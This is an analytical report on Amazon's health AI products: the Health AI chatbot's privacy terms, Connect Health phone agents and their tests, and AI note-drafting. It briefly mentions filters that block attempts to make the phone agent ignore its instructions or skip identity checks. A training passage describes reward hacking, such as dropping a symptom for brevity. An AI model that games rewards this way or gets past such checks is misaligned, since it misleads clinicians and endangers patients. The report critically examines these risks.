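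Suppose a man asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The assistant has his family doctor's file, which shows normal kidney function 18 months ago. Last month a hospital found that his kidneys were failing, which makes ibuprofen dangerous, but the assistant hasn't received those results. A chatbot with no records might have asked about his kidneys, but the assistant may skip the question because the old result was normal. A partial record can therefore be worse than none, unless the assistant gives the date of the result it is relying on and asks whether anything has changed since. Amazon hasn't said whether the assistant checks for gaps in the file.

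Records also contain mistakes. A doctor may enter a suspected diagnosis to justify a test and never remove it after the test comes back negative. An exchange may confuse two patients named Maria Garcia and add one's penicillin allergy to the other's record.

Shopping history, which Health AI can also use, is even less reliable as medical evidence, because a woman who bought a blood pressure monitor may have bought it for her father. A question can also leave unclear who the patient is. Fox News reported that Health AI uses only the account holder's history for personal answers and gives general information about other people's health. This limit is sensible, but a mother who types "what dose of paracetamol for a fever?" without mentioning her six-year-old could get an answer based on her own records.

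### What Amazon promises

Amazon says that all interactions with Health AI take place in a "HIPAA-compliant environment". This describes how Amazon runs the system and doesn't establish that HIPAA protects everything a user types. Amazon Pharmacy and One Medical's medical practices have designated themselves a single covered entity under HIPAA, called Amazon Health Services. Amazon.com is an affiliate outside that entity and has its own privacy notice for personal information that isn't protected health information. In the Pay-per-visit terms of use, Amazon (2024) treats information as covered by HIPAA if a One Medical provider collects it or if Amazon's storefront company receives it as that provider's contractor. The examples it gives of information not covered are harmless, such as the user's device type and time zone.

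Both documents are older than the public version of Health AI, and neither mentions it. They don't settle whether HIPAA protects a shopper who has given the assistant no access to her records and asks it whether she might be pregnant. HIPAA probably protects the chat if Amazon is handling it on One Medical's behalf, but may not if she is simply a customer using a feature of the shop. Amazon's word "all" suggests that it treats both kinds of user alike. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against companies that mislead people about health data. It secured a $1.5 million penalty from GoodRx, a telehealth provider, for failing to tell customers that it had disclosed their health information to third parties for advertising.

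Amazon also reserves the right to revise the health privacy notice at any time and apply the new version to information it already holds. Such clauses are standard in HIPAA notices. But Amazon also publishes a *Consumer Health Data Privacy Disclosure* (2025) to comply with Washington and Nevada laws on health data outside HIPAA, and there it promises never to make its policies materially less protective of data it has already collected unless the affected customers consent.

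Amazon's clearest promise is not to sell personal data, but this doesn't address most of what critics fear. Amazon has its own shop, pharmacy and advertising business, so it could profit from health data without selling any. It can also keep the promise while passing protected health information to contractors who need it for their work, or to the police under a court order, subpoena or warrant. *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a proposal in June to ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems. Such a ban would give Amazon's promise the force of law but would not restrict how Amazon uses the data internally.

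Amazon says it does not use protected health information from One Medical and Amazon Pharmacy to market "general merchandise" in the broader Amazon store, and that Amazon Ads does not use it either. This does not rule out using the information to promote Amazon's own health services. In the privacy notice, Amazon says it will use patients' information to tell them about "our programs and services", and that it will get their authorisation for any marketing that requires it under HIPAA. A One Medical patient with high cholesterol might therefore hear about Amazon Pharmacy.

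In TechRadar's *Amazon's new Health AI Chatbot is rife with potential for misuse*, Matt Evans noticed the same gap. He predicted that users who told the chatbot about poor sleep would see deals on over-the-counter remedies. It is unclear whether a sleeping aid counts as general merchandise. Evans offered no evidence that users had seen such deals, and Amazon says Health AI recommends products only when users ask for them.

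The promise about marketing also does little to protect information Amazon collects through its shop. If Health AI suggests a blood pressure monitor and the user buys one, Amazon.com has a record of the purchase, presumably under its ordinary privacy notice. Amazon.com can then infer much of what the conversation was about without access to it. Amazon's disclosure for Washington and Nevada doesn't help much, because its examples of consumer health data include allergies that customers enter for an Alexa emergency service, palm scans, and certain purchases made with health insurance, but not ordinary purchases of health products.

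In January, when Health AI was only for One Medical members, Amazon also said it did not automatically add conversations to the medical record. Engadget's *Amazon is adding AI-powered assistant to One Medical* noted that this implies an option to add them. Keeping a chat out of the record is useful because other clinics may later receive the record through an exchange, but it doesn't mean that Amazon deletes the chat. The March announcement didn't repeat the January statement, so it is less certain that it applies to people who use Health AI through Amazon.com.

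### Training on "abstracted patterns"

Amazon gives one example of the "abstracted patterns" on which it trains Health AI models. If several patients ask about interactions between medicines, the company may use the patterns in their questions, without their names, to improve answers to similar questions.

That could describe two different practices. Amazon's staff might notice that many people ask about statins and grapefruit, and write new training examples on the subject without using any patient's words. Or Amazon might take real conversations, delete the names and phone numbers, and train on the rest. This would be riskier, because language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and reproduce them. The word "abstracted" fits the first practice better, but it would be odd to stress "without patient names" if no patient's conversation were involved.

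HIPAA has a stricter standard for de-identified data. Either the holder removes 18 kinds of identifier, including exact dates and most of the ZIP code, or an expert determines that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Amazon hasn't said that its training data meets this standard. It may not think it has to, since HIPAA lets providers use protected health information for their own operations, including work to improve quality. Amazon could therefore be using such information only as HIPAA permits, as it says it does, even if the training data were quite detailed.

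Removing a person's name from a conversation often doesn't make it anonymous. If a 34-year-old woman in a small Montana town says she had triplets in March and asks about her epilepsy medicine, her neighbours would know who she was. Software can identify thousands of people by matching such details against another list, such as birth announcements or shopping orders.

Evans gave the example of Flo, a period-tracking app. He wrote that Meta could link Flo's users to their Facebook accounts, even without names, because the data carried a unique identification number. This problem is easier to prevent than the Montana one, since a company can delete a number more easily than it can disguise a detail like triplets. But Amazon could link people to their accounts in the same way if its training data kept any form of account number.

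One Medical already holds the original, named records, so Amazon as a whole has no need to re-identify its patients. The danger is that de-identified data reaches people who are not supposed to know whose it is, such as an engineer on another team or, through a model's answers, the public.

### The Amazon Clinic dispute

Critics' distrust of Amazon's health privacy promises goes back largely to Amazon Clinic. In the service's original terms, Amazon (2022) described itself as a service provider (in HIPAA terms, a business associate) to the outside clinicians who treated patients. But it asked customers to sign a "HIPAA authorization" that gave it much wider rights than that role allows.

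Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post drew attention to the form in May 2023. It let Amazon have the patient's complete file and included a warning that the information "may be re-disclosed", after which HIPAA would no longer protect it. In NPR's *Amazon's 'affordable' health care service has a hidden cost* (2023), Fowler said that people who refused couldn't really become Clinic customers. Amazon instead gave them contact details for its partner clinics. When he tried that route, a treatment that cost about $30 through Amazon would have cost more than $100.

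Senators Peter Welch and Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, on 16 June 2023 to ask what data Amazon Clinic collected and whether Amazon used it for marketing or to develop other products (U.S. Senate, 2023). Eight House Democrats followed on 1 August with a more detailed legal argument (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023). They wrote that HIPAA forbids making treatment conditional on an authorisation and that Amazon was doing so. They also asked whether Amazon had used the data to train AI.

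Their letter includes a footnote, helpful to Amazon, explaining that the law requires the alarming sentence about re-disclosure in any such form. It was unusual that Amazon asked for the authorisation at all. The lawyers and privacy advocates Fowler consulted thought the legality was debatable. Amazon could argue that it was only a marketplace and that the ban on conditions applied to the doctors.

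Amazon said it wanted to keep customers' records if their provider left Clinic, so that customers wouldn't have to fill in the same forms again. That would plausibly justify a much narrower form than the one it used. By August, Amazon was telling customers that they could decline and still get care through Clinic, according to wording quoted in Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *Amazon Clinic announces 50-state rollout 1 August*. This contradicts the House letter of the same date, most likely because Amazon had just changed the process. Amazon did not concede that the criticism had affected its plans. mHealthIntelligence's *Amazon Pauses 50-State Virtual Care Service Expansion* relayed a Politico report of an email that attributed a three-week delay to the senators' letter. Amazon denied this.

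Health AI has a different legal structure. One Medical's practices are part of Amazon's covered entity, so Amazon doesn't need patients to give up HIPAA's protection to keep their records. This is better for patients than the 2023 form. It also means that Amazon no longer needs a special authorisation for some of the things that required one in 2023, such as keeping a patient's history in one place and using it to improve its services.

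The broader objection is to one company having so much information about the same person. In *Amazon Primary Care Financializes Health Data & Threatens Privacy*, published by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, Steve Auerbach argued that Amazon could link patients' health data to their purchases, searches and finances, and said he had "no doubt" that it would. He gave no evidence that it had, and Amazon's promises rule out some of the uses he feared. But outsiders can't check how Amazon separates data between its businesses, and Health AI is designed to combine some of that data when it consults a user's purchases. It is also easier to consent carelessly in an app where people are used to tapping "Continue" to make purchases.

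Patient data can be exposed even if a company keeps its promises about its own conduct. In June 2026 the law firm Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe's *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026) announced an investigation into unauthorised access to an outside company's file storage system that held information on One Medical's older patients. The firm is a weak source because law firms publish such notices to find clients, and it did not connect the breach with Health AI.

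Health AI conversations may be more sensitive than the records in that system because, as Diamond observed, some people tell an AI things they wouldn't tell their doctor. Users have the right to withhold a chat summary only from the clinician treating them, so the clinicians who supervise Amazon's safety programme may still read the conversation if the software passes it to them.

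## March 2026: Amazon Connect Health's telephone agents

AWS's launch notice of 5 March, *Introducing Amazon Connect Health, Agentic AI Built for Healthcare* (2026), declared Connect Health generally available, although three of its five capabilities were still in preview.

| Capability | What it does | Status on 5 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient verification | Checks a caller's identity against the EHR | Generally available |
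| Appointment management | Books, moves and cancels appointments by voice | Preview |
| Patient insights | Summarises a patient's records before a visit | Preview |
| Ambient documentation | Drafts the clinical note during a visit | Generally available |
| Medical coding | Proposes ICD-10 and CPT billing codes | Preview |

One telephone agent handles verification and the other manages appointments. At launch, hospitals and clinics got both through Amazon Connect, AWS's general call-centre system, while companies that build clinical software got the tools for notes, summaries and billing codes, according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Connect Health*. Patients would notice the appointment agent most, but it stayed in preview until 17 November, according to Pennic's *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access* (2026).

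AWS justifies the agents by saying that hospital staff spend up to 80% of a call gathering information from separate systems. The figure comes from AWS's own conversations with large health systems, and "up to" suggests it describes the worst of them. Amazon also wrote at the launch that 89% of patients gave problems with navigating care as their reason for switching providers. Kayser later reported the finding, which came from a survey by the consultancy Accenture, more carefully. Of the patients who had switched, 89% named ease of navigation as a reason, though they may have had other reasons too.

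### One call, step by step

In Amazon's example, a patient phones and says, "I want to see my doctor after work next week." Speech recognition software first turns the patient's words into text for the language model.

The verification agent then has to establish who she is. AWS's *How We Built Healthcare AI You Can Trust*, from May 2026, lists five details the agent can ask for: phone number, date of birth, ZIP code, the last four digits of the Social Security number, and the medical record number, which a hospital assigns to each patient's file. The hospital must require at least three. According to *Agent customization* in AWS's user guide, the agent asks for a phone number or record number, then the date of birth, then the ZIP code or Social Security digits, and checks the answers against the EHR.

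If the hospital chooses phone number, birth date and ZIP code, a close relative could pass the check. Human clerks often ask for the same details, so the agent isn't necessarily less secure, though a clerk might notice that a caller sounds far too young to be the patient.

The agent then checks Joan's insurance, if the hospital has turned that step on. It converts her words into insurers' terms, such as "spouse" for "husband". It selects one plan if she has several, checks that she is eligible, and looks up her copay, the part of the bill she pays herself. According to AWS's *Setting up Amazon Connect Health*, the check runs through the eligibility company the hospital already uses.

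The appointment agent classifies Joan's request as booking, rescheduling, cancelling or looking up a visit. It finds her doctor in the EHR, asks which days and times suit her, and offers her open slots. If she says "after work", the agent needs to ask what time she means, because it could be 3:30 for a teacher and 7:00 for a shop manager. Joan picks a slot, the agent enters it in the EHR, and a synthetic voice confirms it.

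A hospital can give the agent less freedom than this. It can turn off individual tasks, such as cancellations, and have staff take those calls. It can also have the agent collect Joan's preferences and leave the booking to a person. Joan then couldn't book instantly at night, but a clerk may notice that her usual doctor is on leave or that she needs a longer visit. This would be a sensible way to start. Naji Shafi, AWS's director of healthcare AI, told Kayser that he advises health systems to "start narrow and prove it out".

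### The decision tree

When AWS announced the preview in November 2025, it contrasted its agents with chatbots that follow "rigid scripts". The account from May 2026 describes a more constrained system, in which all the telephone agents follow a decision tree. At each step, the agent checks whether the caller has met the conditions for continuing. It then uses the right tool, such as a calendar search, and puts the result into words.

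The language model can therefore handle varied wording but has little freedom to change the order of events. Joan can give her birthday as "May fourteenth, fifty-eight" or "five, fourteen, fifty-eight", and the model should understand either. She can't reach the calendar until her details match a record, however persuasively she talks.

The appointment times come from the EHR, so the model is much less likely to invent one. Without that data, a language model might offer 5:15 on Tuesday because it sounds like something a receptionist would say. The tree also catches some mistakes before they affect later steps. If the agent mishears Joan's birth date, the match fails and the agent asks again instead of booking a visit in a stranger's name.

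The tree can't catch a mistake that satisfies its conditions. Suppose the hospital employs both a Dr. Braun and a Dr. Brown, and the speech software picks the wrong one. Because that doctor exists and the slot is free, the booking goes through. Or a patient says "I can't make Thursday", meaning he wants another day, and the agent cancels his visit. If the agent read the booking back, a caller who was listening would catch some of these errors.

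### When the call goes to a person

AWS lists four main reasons for passing a call to staff: a medical emergency, a request to speak to a person, signs of frustration, and a request that is too complex or outside the agent's job. The agent also transfers the call after three failed attempts at a task. Each stage of the tree has its own route to a human, so a caller who mentions chest pain while giving her ZIP code shouldn't have to finish the identity check. Hospitals can add their own criteria.

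Filters on Amazon Bedrock block abusive content, insurance fraud and attempts to get the agent to ignore its instructions or bypass the identity check. AWS tuned these filters with DSPy, a tool that automatically rewrites a model's instructions and tests which versions produce the desired answers.

Software can easily count three failed attempts or detect the words "I want to talk to someone", but emergencies are harder to identify. According to Kayser, Shafi said in November that AWS uses deterministic rules for situations that require a human. Such a rule could transfer every caller who says "chest pain", regardless of how the language model interpreted the rest of the call. As with the red-flag list in Tempe, though, a caller may describe the symptom in words that no rule covers, and then the language model has to recognise the danger.

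A transfer also requires someone to answer. AWS promotes round-the-clock booking as a main benefit, but many scheduling offices close at five. A large hospital may have a nurse line for a caller who mentions a worrying symptom at 2 a.m., but a small clinic may not. AWS leaves the details of the handoff to the health system and does not appear to have said what the agent does when nobody picks up. A hospital should test this before using the agent at night.

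TechInformed reported that, according to AWS's user guide, Connect Health is not a medical device and providers are fully responsible for coordinating patients' care. AWS's position is therefore that the hospital is responsible if the agent books an appointment for someone who needed an ambulance, even though AWS built the system that should have recognised the emergency.

### Tests with simulated patients

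AWS tested the telephone agents on language models that played patients with varied profiles, tasks and levels of difficulty. It weighted the cases to resemble the mix of real calls. The agents verified identity successfully in 92.3% of cases, completed the insurance check in 88.5% and met the patient's goal for an appointment in 78.2%. Verification reduced average handling time by 20%. AWS didn't give the number of conversations or the baseline for the handling time.

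Joan needs all three stages to work. If each rate applies only to callers who passed the stage before, then of 1,000 callers:

- 923 get through the identity check
- 817 of those get through the insurance check
- 639 of those get the appointment they wanted

So the agents would complete about 64% of bookings from start to finish. AWS does not state this figure, and it may be too low. If AWS measured the 78.2% over whole calls, including the identity and insurance checks, then the overall rate is about 78%. But AWS reports a separate rate for each agent, so multiplying the rates is the more natural interpretation. If a hospital switched off the insurance check, the agents would complete about 72% of bookings.

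AWS compares its results with an industry average of about 70% for "first call resolution", the share of callers whose problem a call centre solves without a second call. This comparison is weak, partly because human staff also take the billing disputes and confused referrals that AWS's agents would hand over, so their 70% covers harder work. AWS's simulated patients also couldn't call back a week later to report a wrong booking. A 64% success rate for complete calls would be below the average, even though two of AWS's three separate rates look well above it.

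On the other hand, staff can still resolve the calls that the agent transfers to them. Joan would lose a few minutes and be a little frustrated, but if staff resolve most of the transferred calls, the hospital as a whole could resolve well over 70% of calls.

How the agents failed matters more. A transfer to a clerk is a nuisance, but booking the wrong doctor wastes a visit, and booking an appointment for a caller with stroke symptoms could kill her. AWS's success rates don't separate these outcomes. AWS also measured "escalation success rates" in the same tests but didn't publish them, although a hospital would need those results most. The 92.3% figure for verification doesn't show how often the agent would let the wrong person through.

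AWS also did not say whether the simulated patients spoke aloud. If they exchanged text with the agents, the tests did not cover speech recognition or the effects of bad mobile connections and background television noise.

### The results from UC San Diego Health

The main evidence from real calls comes from UC San Diego Health, a university hospital system with 3.2 million patient interactions a year. Amazon wrote at the launch that the system was saving one minute per call and moving 630 staff hours a week from verifying patients to helping them. It also said that 30% fewer callers were hanging up before they got an answer, and up to 60% fewer in some departments. CX Today, a trade publication, called the numbers "hard to argue with", but AWS has published so little about how it got them that they are difficult to check.

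The figures are at least arithmetically possible. Saving 630 hours a week at one minute per call would take 37,800 calls. UC San Diego Health has 3.2 million interactions a year, or about 61,500 a week, so the agent would have to save a minute on roughly three in five of them. If "interactions" includes text messages, the required share of phone calls would be higher.

That is a lot for a pilot, which is what Constellation Research's *AWS launches Amazon Health Connect* (2026) called it after a briefing by AWS. The pilot may have been very large, or AWS may have multiplied a saving from some calls by the number of calls the agent could eventually take. Either way, the minute and the 630 hours may be the same measurement expressed in two ways, since Kayser wrote that the first "translates to" the second.

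An AWS spokesperson told Kayser in November that the minute was saved from a four-minute average. The cut is 25% if calls averaged four minutes before the change, or 20% if that is the new average. Only staff save this time, because callers still have to give their details, now to a machine. The saving is also little evidence of how well the booking agent works, since the 630 hours came from verification. The only published success rate for booking comes from AWS's simulations.

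The figure for abandoned calls is harder to interpret because AWS gave no starting rate. A 30% cut would keep 30 more callers in every 1,000 on the line if 10% used to hang up, but only six if 2% did. UC San Diego Health may have been closer to the lower figure. *How UC San Diego Health transformed patient access across its health system*, an undated Becker's Hospital Review report on a supplier-sponsored webinar, credits an earlier phone system from Parlance with cutting abandonment from double digits to under 2%. That rate may have applied only to the central contact centre, or may have risen again, but otherwise Amazon had little left to improve. The same article puts first-call resolution at around 80%, which is another reason to doubt that 70% is the right target for AWS's agents.

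AWS's definition of an abandoned call also matters. When an agent answers on the first ring, callers have no queue to abandon. AWS may count a call as answered even if the caller hangs up because they dislike the synthetic voice. It hasn't said how it treats such calls.

AWS has not published any comparison with a control group. According to a sponsored article in Healthcare Dive, UC San Diego Health also began routing calls by what the caller wanted and gave managers live dashboards and near real-time transcripts. Any of these changes could shorten queues, as could hiring more staff, and comparing a busy month with a quiet one could make queues look shorter. CX Today wrote that the health system's calls go to "tens of contact centers", so it could easily have run a fair test by switching the agent on in half of them and comparing the two groups for a few months.

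The "up to 60%" figure adds little, because among dozens of departments, a few will do much better than average by luck, especially if they get few calls. If the overall reduction was 30%, other departments must have had smaller reductions.

Almost every report of these results relies on AWS as its source. Fierce Healthcare's *AWS offers agentic AI solution to tackle scheduling* took them from the launch post, and TechTarget's *AWS Unveils Amazon Connect Health* took the abandonment figures from Shafi. The closest thing to the hospital's own account is an interview that Kathrina Bidwell, who runs its Care Navigation Hub, gave at a health technology conference in March. According to HealthTech's *HIMSS26* (2026), using AI in the contact centre saved more than 300 staff hours on one of the busiest days of the year.

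If each call saved a minute, saving 300 hours in a single day would take 18,000 calls. An average weekday has about 12,300 interactions of all kinds, though the Monday after a holiday could well bring 18,000 calls. But HealthTech's summary doesn't attribute the saving to verification alone, so it can't confirm AWS's number. The summary does suggest that the hospital's managers are pleased with the technology, which is some evidence in its favor.

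In November, AWS's product page, *Amazon Connect Health*, still showed the same figures as in March. By then, AWS could have reported whether the savings had lasted and how many callers the agent had failed to verify.

### Callers it may serve badly

In July 2026 the telephone agents worked only in English, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect Health FAQs*. The November product page doesn't mention languages, so a hospital with many Spanish-speaking patients should ask AWS about Spanish support before buying. The company's publicity could easily mislead the hospital, because AWS wrote in a review of its December 2025 conference that the speech models behind the agents understood "multiple languages and accents". A speech model may well handle Spanish, but AWS still has to build and test a Spanish version of the product.

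AWS's design transfers callers with language difficulties to staff. A woman who speaks only Spanish would wait for a person, while an English speaker would get an appointment straight away. She might still be better off than before if enough English speakers leave the queue.

English speakers with strong accents may fare worse than people who speak no English, because the agent has less reason to transfer them immediately and may ask them to repeat a birth date three times first. AWS has published no success rates by accent, age or disability, and the rate for some groups could be much lower than the 92.3% average.

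Callers with hearing loss may mishear the agent. They can ask it to repeat itself, which some would prefer to asking a hurried clerk who might get irritated. But a caller who mishears "fifteen" as "fifty" without realising it may turn up at the wrong time.

Some callers can't give the details the hospital has on file. If the hospital checks phone number, birth date and ZIP code, a man who has changed his number and moved house since his last visit will fail two of the three checks. A clerk could search for his name and ask about his last appointment. A daughter phoning for a father with dementia may not know which number the hospital has for him, although AWS says verification works for caregivers too. Both callers should eventually reach a person, but service would be slower for people who move often or depend on others to phone for them, and these people tend to need more care than average.

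### What happens to the call data

AWS described the preview as having a "zero-persistence architecture", meaning the agents fetch information from the EHR during the call and don't store it. This is a good design because it avoids creating a second copy of the patient's file for somebody to steal. But the description covers data from the EHR, and a call produces new data. When the agent transfers Joan, the clerk sees a summary of what she wanted. UC San Diego Health also transcribes calls. A transcript in which Joan explains why she needs the doctor may reveal more than the calendar entry.

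The hospital has to decide how long to keep such transcripts and who may read them. AWS, as a business associate, can use them only as HIPAA and its contract with the hospital allow. AWS encrypts the data by default with a key it manages, or the hospital can supply its own. Encryption protects the transcripts if a disk is stolen, but it doesn't stop an employee with a valid login from reading them out of curiosity.

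AWS says it trains its health models on real-world, de-identified medical data. It hasn't said whether this includes its customers' phone calls, so a hospital should settle the question in its contract with AWS.

### The effect on call-centre staff

Amazon says the agents free staff "to focus on what only humans can do", and the sponsored article in Healthcare Dive describes the goal as augmenting staff instead of replacing them. The 630 hours saved each week at UC San Diego Health equal the work of about 16 full-time employees. AWS says those hours now go to helping patients directly, which is plausible in a system with growing demand and callers still waiting. A hospital short of money could just as easily leave 16 vacancies unfilled.

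AWS sells to both kinds of customer. Its ordinary Amazon Connect system includes a planning tool that AWS advertises as a way to "better manage labor costs". According to an AWS case study, JMC, a health provider that uses the system, cut its call centre's operating expenses by 30%. A representative said JMC wanted to augment people, not displace them. Both can be true, because some of the saving came from cheaper technology. The study doesn't include the number of people who worked at the call centre before and after.

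The jobs that remain will probably get harder. If the agents take the simple bookings, staff will be left with frightened or angry callers and people who have already failed the identity check three times. Staff's average call will take longer even if they work just as well. If managers keep the old targets for calls per day, like those One Medical's phone staff complained about in 2021, they would push staff to rush the patients who most need time.

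## March to May 2026: drafting clinical notes and pre-visit summaries

Joan's call ended with an appointment. Connect Health can also summarise her records before the visit and draft the note afterwards, if the maker of her doctor's software has built in those tools.

### The summary before the visit

AWS estimates that a clinician typically takes 8 to 12 minutes to review a patient's records by hand. A general language model can do it much faster, but AWS found three faults in the results. The summaries repeated facts, dwelt on long-standing conditions at the expense of recent changes, and were too long, with little that bore on the coming visit. AWS therefore divided the work into steps:

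1. Software reads the patient's EHR data and documents, converting scanned pages to text.
2. A language model extracts individual medical facts, such as active conditions, trends in test results and overdue care, and removes duplicates.
3. The system criticises its own output, checking that it fits this patient and matters clinically.
4. It links each statement to the raw records that support it.
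5. It writes the final summary for the type of visit, using a template that AWS developed with clinical specialists.

The second step is difficult because it has to merge duplicate entries without losing real changes. Joan's file may contain "hypertension" in her list of diagnoses, "HTN" in a cardiologist's letter and "high blood pressure" in a dozen old notes, which should all become one fact. But "amlodipine 5 mg" in January and "amlodipine 10 mg" in June also look like duplicates, and merging them would hide a change of dose.

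Depending on the template, the summary emphasises screening tests and vaccinations before a routine check-up, or the procedure and signs of recovery after an operation. The system accepts at most ten documents per job, though a single PDF can have up to 3,000 pages. If Joan has 40 separate letters from specialists, somebody has to combine them or choose which to submit, and the summary can't draw on any letters left out.

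AWS reports that, in tests with real patient data, source records accurately supported more than 99% of the sentences in these summaries. That is a good result, although a language model did the judging and AWS hasn't published the number of patients. Even at 99%, about one in four 30-sentence summaries would contain at least one unsupported sentence, if errors fall at random.

The bigger limitation is that the figure measures whether the records support what the summary says, not whether the summary is complete. A summary that said only "Joan has high blood pressure" would score 100%, even if it left out her kidney disease. To measure omissions, AWS would have to list the facts in the records that a doctor needs for the visit and count how many appear in the summary. Its automated judge already compares facts in the records with facts in the summary, so AWS may have this number, but it hasn't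 published it.

Omissions may well be more common than invented content. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* cites research on notes written by language models, in which clinicians annotated nearly 13,000 sentences. They found rates of about 1.5% for invented content and 3.5% for omissions. The notes were of consultations, not summaries of old records, but a test like AWS's would have missed the omissions.

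### From the conversation to the note

Clinics are responsible for getting patients' consent before using ambient documentation, an enhanced version of HealthScribe. *Ambient documentation*, a chapter of AWS's user guide, tells them to get consent from everyone in the room. It says clinics should tell patients that an AI provider will record the visit, that their information may go to service providers, and that they can decline without any effect on their care. The guide's sample script mentions the recording and the AI but omits the sharing and the right to decline without consequences, so reading only the script would not meet AWS's own advice.

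The service transcribes the conversation live, using the microphone in an ordinary laptop or phone. Like HealthScribe, it labels each speaker as a clinician or a patient, and numbers them if there is more than one of either. The guide doesn't mention a label for relatives. If Joan's husband comes along and says he has stopped taking his tablets, the software presumably labels him as a second patient, and the draft could attribute his remark to her.

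When the visit ends, the model drafts the note. The software company can pick one of seven standard layouts or supply its own, such as an old note for the model to imitate. AWS reports that drafts follow well-designed layouts 97.7% of the time, which measures format, not accuracy.

The software company can also send the model up to 10 kilobytes of Joan's history, roughly 1,600 words. The note can then include facts that nobody mentioned during the visit, such as the dose of a drug Joan can't name. This saves the doctor from looking up the dose, but if Joan's medication list is outdated, the note can include outdated information too.

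AWS requires a trained medical professional to review everything the service writes before anyone uses it in care. That includes the after-visit summary, which describes the visit to the patient in plain language and includes her medicines and instructions. The service writes this summary from the draft note, not the transcript, so the two documents should agree, but they will also share any mistakes. Because the service produces both when the session ends, a doctor who corrects the note apparently has to make the same correction in Joan's summary.

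### Evidence mapping on a short note

Suppose Joan tells her doctor that she has had headaches most evenings for about two weeks and that she gets dizzy when she stands up. Her blood pressure is 152/94. The doctor asks whether she is taking her amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, and she answers, "Mostly." He tells her that they might raise the dose, but that he would like a week of readings from home first. The draft note has four sentences, each with a link:

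| Sentence in the draft | Linked source | What the doctor finds on checking |
|---|---|---|
| Patient reports evening headaches for two weeks. | Joan's words in the transcript | Correct |
| Blood pressure is 152/94. | The doctor's words in the transcript | Correct |
| Patient takes amlodipine 5 mg daily. | The medication list sent before the visit | The list matches, but Joan said "Mostly" |
| Plan: increase amlodipine. | "We might raise the dose" in the transcript | He hadn't decided |

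The links make the last two errors quick to find if the doctor opens them. They don't help with the dizziness, because the draft leaves it out. Yet the dizziness is what he most needs to remember when he decides on the dose, since a stronger blood pressure drug could make Joan fall.

At the launch, AWS promised that clinicians could tap any AI output and immediately see the evidence. But the service delivers the links to that evidence as data, and the software company has to build the display. Few doctors will use the links if the company puts them several menus deep.

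### How AWS trained the note-writing model

AWS started with a small language model and trained it on good notes that people had annotated by hand. This method, called supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the desired output more likely for a given input. Here the input was a transcript with relevant history, and the output was the note. AWS focused most on the "assessment and plan", where the doctor records what she thinks is wrong and what she will do about it, because later treatment and billing depend on that section.

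AWS then compared the fine-tuned model with a larger general model that was given only instructions and examples. The fine-tuned model wrote notes 2.2 times as fast, at 1/180th of the cost. According to AWS, it had half as many "documentation adherence issues", and its notes were 35% shorter but no less clinically complete.

The comparison changes both the model's size and its training, so it doesn't show that small models write better notes. A large model with the same fine-tuning might beat both. AWS also didn't name the models, give the number of notes or define an adherence issue, which could be anything from a misplaced heading to a missing diagnosis. The saving is easier to believe, because small models are much cheaper to run, but it goes to AWS first. Customers pay $99 per user per month for up to 600 visits, or at least 16.5 cents a visit, according to a TechCrunch report cited in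 TechRepublic's *AWS Launches Amazon Connect Health for AI-Powered Healthcare Administration*.

In a further experiment, AWS added reinforcement learning after fine-tuning a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own notes instead of copying an example answer. Software scores the notes, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

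AWS used a version called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several notes for the same visit, and the algorithm compares each score, or reward, with those of the rest of the group:

advantage = (the note's reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose four notes on Joan's visit score 4, 6, 6 and 8. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training makes the model more likely to write notes like the one that scored 8 and less likely to write notes like the one that scored 4. It compares notes on the same visit because some visits are harder to write up than others. A score of 6 may be excellent for a confused 40-minute conversation but poor for a flu jab.

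AWS first combined all its rewards into a single score, but the resulting model did no better than one trained with fine-tuning alone. AWS then trained a model in successive stages, each with one objective, and this model beat fine-tuning alone on automatic measures. People who compared the notes rated the staged model's as equally good or better. AWS says the stages also minimised "reward hacking", which means getting a high score without doing the job well.

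A combined score could encourage this. If a note gained points for completeness and brevity, deleting Joan's dizziness might lose one point for completeness but gain two for brevity, raising the total while making the note worse. With a completeness reward alone, the model could raise its score by copying most of the transcript. AWS doesn't explain why separate stages helped. Perhaps its developers could see how each reward was changing the notes and stop before they got worse. Separate stages don't fully solve the problem, because a late stage that rewards short notes could still teach the model to leave out what an earlier one taught it to include.

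The automatic measures are weak evidence of better notes if they resemble the rewards the model trained on. The human ratings are more convincing, but AWS gives no numbers for either. Someone comparing two notes without the recording also can't tell if both leave something out.

### A million visits and a 275% rise

At the launch, AWS said that One Medical had used ambient documentation in more than a million visits and that Netsmart, which makes software for more than 1,300 client organisations, had seen adoption rise by 275%.

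The million visits show that the technology works well enough for daily use in a large practice. They must include visits from before Connect Health existed, since AWS announced the figure on launch day and One Medical had been using HealthScribe since 2024. One Medical is also part of Amazon, so its choice of supplier is weak evidence of how the product compares with others. AWS didn't give the total number of visits in the same period, so it's unclear how often One Medical's clinicians chose to leave the tool off.

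A 275% rise means 3.75 times as many users as before, but Netsmart didn't give the starting number or explain what it counted. Growth from 20 organisations to 75, for example, would be a 275% rise. If Netsmart counted client organisations, the starting number can't have been much more than 350, because the final number would then exceed its total number of clients. Netsmart also credited the tool with better staff retention but gave no figures.

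Neither company reported how many errors the drafts contained, how much clinicians had to change, or how many minutes the drafts saved. AWS's *How Amazon Connect Health brings agentic AI to the point of care* gives an illustration in which a clinician seeing a patient with high blood pressure and headaches finishes the paperwork in under two minutes, compared with a "typical" 10 to 15 minutes by hand. AWS cites no study for either number.

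### What the trials found

Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of Connect Health, so the best independent evidence comes from trials of competing software, which doctors usually call "AI scribes". The journal NEJM AI published two randomised trials of AI scribes in late 2025.

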